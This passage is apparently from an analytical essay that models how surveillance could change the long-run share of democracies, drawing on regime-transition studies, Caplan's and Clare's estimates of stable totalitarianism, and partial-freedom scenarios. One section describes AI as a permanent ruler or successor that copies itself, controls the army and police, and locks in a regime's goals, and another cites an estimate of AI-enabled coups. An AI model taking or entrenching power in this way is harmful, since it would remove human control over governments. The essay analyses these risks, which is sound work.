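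Change is also slow, so even if surveillance cut the entry rate by nine-tenths, a world that began 80 percent democratic would still be mostly democratic a century later. Starting from today's share, democracy would still spread if the entry rate halved, though less than it otherwise would.

Doubling the breakdown rate has the same long-run effect as halving the entry rate, because the long-run share depends only on the ratio between the two. But the share moves halfway to its new level in about 23 years if the breakdown rate doubles, compared with about 46 years if the entry rate halves.

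An entry rate of zero and a low one give similar results for a long time, then diverge. After a century, the democratic share is 48 percent with no entry and 54 percent with a low rate. After 500 years, the shares are 7 and 30 percent. As long as some autocracies open up, they replace some of the democracies that fail. If none ever do, every breakdown is permanent, and democracies eventually disappear unless their breakdown rate is also zero. With a breakdown rate of only 0.05 percent a year, half of them would be gone in about 1,400 years.

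### The long run under each answer

Disagreements about surveillance can be expressed as rates. These are still rough, invented numbers for rich countries, starting from 2 and 0.5 percent.

| If surveillance… | Entry rate | Breakdown rate | Long-run share of democracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| cannot find new opponents | 2% | 0.5% | 80% |
| prevents every collapse through protest | 1.5% | 0.5% | 75% |
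| also prevents every collapse through an election | 1.1% | 0.5% | 69% |
| also keeps officials and soldiers loyal | 0.2% | 0.5% | 29% |
| doesn't help autocrats but doubles breakdowns | 2% | 1% | 67% |
| keeps almost all autocrats in power and doubles breakdowns | 0.2% | 1% | 17% |

The second and third rows use Frantz and colleagues' finding that protests and elections each ended 23 percent of the dictatorships that fell between 2001 and 2017. That finding covers collapses of any kind, so applying the same percentages to democratizations is an assumption. Even under that assumption, surveillance that completely stopped protest would lower the share by only five points. Studies of facial recognition in China suggest that its effect on protest is much smaller than that.

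The big drop comes in the fourth row, where surveillance also prevents the crises inside the regime that usually bring rulers down. The 0.2 percent in that row is a guess about a ruler who can rely on software and machines instead of people who might refuse orders.

Automation could lead to a worse outcome than any row in the table. If wealth protects democracies because the economy needs educated workers, a rich democracy that no longer needs them might be as fragile as a poorer one. Przeworski and Limongi found a breakdown rate of 3.3 percent for democracies with incomes between $3,001 and $4,000. That rate, combined with an entry rate of 0.2 percent, would leave about 6 percent of countries democratic.

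### What the model leaves out

Growth is the most important omission, because democracies fail less often as countries get richer. If growth halved the breakdown rate while surveillance halved the entry rate, the long-run share of democracies would stay at 80 percent.

Transitions also come in waves. Communist governments across Eastern Europe fell within months of each other, so an average entry rate of 2 percent may reflect twenty years with few transitions followed by a few years with many. A decade with few transitions is weak evidence that surveillance is preventing them. The calculation also leaves out conquest. Foreign armies ended autocracy in Germany, Italy and Japan, and a powerful autocracy could end democracy in its neighbors.

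The model counts countries rather than people. Democracies make up nearly half of all countries, but 74 percent of the world's population lives under autocratic rule, according to WEXFO's *V-Dem 2026 freedom of expression under historic pressure* (2026). A transition in China would change that figure more than dozens of transitions elsewhere.

The model also assumes that the rates stay the same. *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (Klimm, 2022) makes the same assumption but estimates the rates from the Polity2 scores of 193 countries between 1800 and 2018. It treats each of the 21 possible scores as a separate state, and a country's chance of moving to another depends only on its current score. On average, a country at −10 takes 84 years to rise above zero, and a country at +10 takes 337 years to fall below it. These times correspond to rates of about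 1.2 and 0.3 percent a year, which would again give a share of 80 percent in the simple formula.

Klimm's full model is less favorable to democracy. In the long run, 46 percent of countries are full democracies, 26 percent are partial democracies and 28 percent are autocracies. The share of autocracies first rises until 2063, because many countries are now partial democracies, which are unstable. Removing the collapse of the Soviet Union from the data hardly changes the long-run result. But Klimm thinks the model probably overstates the movement toward democracy, because incomes rose so much over the two centuries the data covers. If surveillance has broken the link between prosperity and liberalization, rates from that period overstate how much countries will democratize in the future.

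Regimes may also become more durable with age. Uhlig, Pirker-Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Critical dynamics govern the evolution of political regimes*, measured how long countries stayed in roughly the same political condition between 1900 and 2021. Most spells were short, but a few were so long that the average may have no stable value. On their fitted curve, a spell that has lasted 40 years has an even chance of lasting another 40. If spells ended at a constant rate, their age would make no difference.

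This seems to conflict with Klimm, who tested whether a country's earlier scores help predict its next one and found that a model without memory fits best. But with 21 possible scores, a model with memory has thousands of extra probabilities to estimate, so the test could easily miss a real effect of memory. The long spells could also arise because the data mix fragile countries with durable ones. In that case, the fragile autocracies democratize first and the durable ones remain, so the entry rate would fall over time even without any surveillance technology.

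Uhlig and colleagues also looked for the kinds of regime that countries tended to stay in. Stable democracies existed in every period they studied. Stable hybrid regimes and monarchies disappeared around the middle of the twentieth century. Stable autocracies became common after 1960 and have since become somewhat less common.

### Five thousand years of autocracy

The first states appeared about five thousand years ago, and almost all states were autocracies until about two centuries ago. A few small Greek states came close to democracy for a couple of hundred years. But states with democratic features tended to lose them as they expanded or came under the influence of larger states.

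Judged against this record, democracy is an exception that has not lasted long enough to show that it will continue. Other trends have reversed after about two centuries, such as witch hunting in Europe, which became widespread in the sixteenth century and had nearly stopped by the early eighteenth. But some trends have lasted much longer, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam and the rise of states. To extrapolate properly, someone would have to count how many trends that had lasted two centuries went on to last several more.

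A better objection is that those earlier states were poor, rural and mostly illiterate. If every country were like the poorest ones that Przeworski and Limongi studied, in the long run 5 percent would be democracies. So thousands of years of autocracy before industry are roughly what modernization theory would predict, and they are weak evidence about how rich countries will govern themselves.

The old record would become relevant again if automation took away the leverage that industry gave ordinary people.

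### Why totalitarian regimes have ended

Stable totalitarianism is a regime of total control that lasts indefinitely because nothing inside or outside can end it. This is a much stronger idea than durable autocracy, because a totalitarian government demands complete obedience in every part of life, while many autocracies leave people alone if they stay out of politics.

In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, Clare (2024) names three things that have ended totalitarian regimes: foreign enemies, resistance at home and the problem of succession. Nazi Germany and the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia lost wars. The Soviet Union collapsed a few years after Gorbachev took over.

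The economist Bryan Caplan examined succession in his essay *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), highlights of which he posted on Econlib (2005) while writing it. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let people in China resume fairly normal lives after Mao's death. Caplan wondered whether these regimes had to soften or were just unlucky. If it was bad luck, a later regime could learn from their mistakes.

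Caplan thought a totalitarian regime could last if it kept choosing successors as committed as its founders. That is difficult while freer countries exist. To keep up with them, a regime has to let its future leaders learn about the outside world, and what they learn weakens their faith in the system. He concluded that the main dangers were any technology that solves the succession problem and any movement toward world government, which would remove the freer countries.

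Caplan put the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years, and then last for at least a thousand more, at 5 percent. 80,000 Hours also quotes his estimates under particular conditions:

- If the number of independent countries does not fall, 0.1 percent.
- If it falls to one, 25 percent.
- If genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and parents are free to use it as they choose, 3 percent.
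- If governments heavily regulate the same technology, 10 percent.

Caplan acknowledges that these are guesses. In them, going from many countries to one raises the risk 250-fold, far more than screening does in either case, so his argument depends mainly on the number of countries. On Econlib (2008) he warned that people who want a world government to prevent global catastrophes could help bring about something worse. Clare accepts that risk but thinks the world may still need strong international institutions to control dangerous technologies.

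### AI as a permanent successor

Caplan worried about screening people for obedience, but a ruler with advanced AI might not need a human successor at all. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI as capable as humans would make it possible to preserve a set of goals almost perfectly and build institutions that pursue them for millions of years.

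Human institutions drift because each generation interprets its instructions differently, but software can be copied exactly. An AI in charge of a state could keep many copies of itself in different places, compare them to find and correct errors, and move to new hardware as the old wore out. If it also controlled the army and the police, the regime would continue unchanged after the ruler's death.

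This is a much stronger claim than saying that surveillance makes autocracies last longer. A regime with a 2 percent yearly risk of ending has about one chance in 600 million of lasting a thousand years. At 0.2 percent, it has about a 14 percent chance. Even odds require a yearly risk below 0.07 percent, and even odds of lasting a million years require a risk a thousand times lower. Better policing won't achieve that, because even very rare accidents become likely over such long periods. Only a system that can repair itself and has no serious rivals could come close.

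Preserving a goal is also easier than staying in power. The AI would have to handle wars, disasters and inventions that its builders never imagined. Before giving it control of the army, the ruler would have to be sure that it had the intended goals, and the methods for checking this are still unreliable. Finnveden and colleagues' argument depends on someone solving this problem.

### Multiplying the steps

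Clare's main reply is that permanence requires several unlikely things to happen. He made a rough calculation for the next century:

1. The chance that future technology makes permanent rule technically possible is 25 percent.
2. If it does, the chance that a leader or group tries to use it is 25 percent.
3. If someone tries, the chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed is 5 percent.

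Multiplying these three estimates gives about 0.3 percent. Clare says he is very uncertain about all three, and doubling each one raises the result to 2.5 percent. AI has advanced quickly since 2024, so the first estimate may now look too low, but raising only that one to 75 percent gives about 0.9 percent.

The third figure matters most, and it is the hardest to support with evidence because nobody has ever come close to succeeding. Clare keeps it low partly because he expects the rest of the world to resist. The estimate therefore depends on what other countries do, and they may not notice the danger until one government is already far ahead.

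Davidson estimates a 10 percent chance of an AI-enabled coup within 30 years. This doesn't contradict Clare's figure, because it covers only seizing power, and many people who seized power lost it within a few years.

### One country, the whole world or Singapore

Clare's calculation leaves out a less dramatic possibility he also describes, in which only one large country becomes a permanent autocracy. Its government would not need to conquer anyone or develop the technology first, since it could buy, copy or steal it. *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power* argues that people pay too much attention to new inventions such as drone armies. Even without AI, Stalin and Mao each had enough control that nobody could realistically replace them.

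Stalin and Mao still died, and their successors changed course. To make such control permanent, a government would have to solve the succession problem while its citizens and officials could still see an alternative in other countries. It would also have to keep up with those countries economically and militarily. If AI did most of its research, it would have less need to send students abroad or welcome foreign experts, which would make Caplan's dilemma easier to escape.

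People can also leave a single country. A central objection in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* is that nobody could "vote with their feet" against a world government. East Germany's crisis in 1989 began with people leaving through Hungary. Emigration is a weaker check on a country as large as China, because no other country would accept more than a small share of its people. Its police can also already use ticket records to stop someone from boarding a train. But even a few million emigrants can take valuable skills with them and tell relatives what life is like elsewhere.

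Another possible outcome is a rich, partly free autocracy like Singapore, whose citizens can travel, own property and rely on the courts in business disputes. If surveillance breaks the link between prosperity and democracy, some rich autocracies might end up like this, with citizens who are freer than when the country was poor but still can't remove the government.

A model with only two kinds of regime can't show this. Mainwaring and Pérez-Liñán (2014), in *Long-Run Equilibrium for the Proportion of Competitive Regimes*, derived a formula for three, adding semi-democracies. The formula also works if the three categories are closed autocracies, partly free regimes like Singapore's, and democracies. In their version, countries move between closed autocracy and each of the other two categories, but not directly between partial freedom and democracy.

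Suppose that 2 percent of closed autocracies still open up each year, but surveillance leaves half of those only partly free. Suppose also that 0.5 percent of democracies and 0.5 percent of partly free regimes fall back into closed autocracy each year. In the long run, 40 percent of countries would be democracies, 40 percent would be partly free and 20 percent would be closed autocracies. Without surveillance, 80 percent would be democracies and 20 percent closed autocracies. Surveillance would therefore leave the share of closed autocracies unchanged but halve the share of countries where voters can replace their rulers.

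The result changes a great deal if partial freedom is a stage on the way to democracy, as it was in Taiwan. If just 1 percent of partly free regimes became democracies each year, the long-run share of democracies would rise from 40 to 67 percent, and the partly free share would fall to 13 percent.
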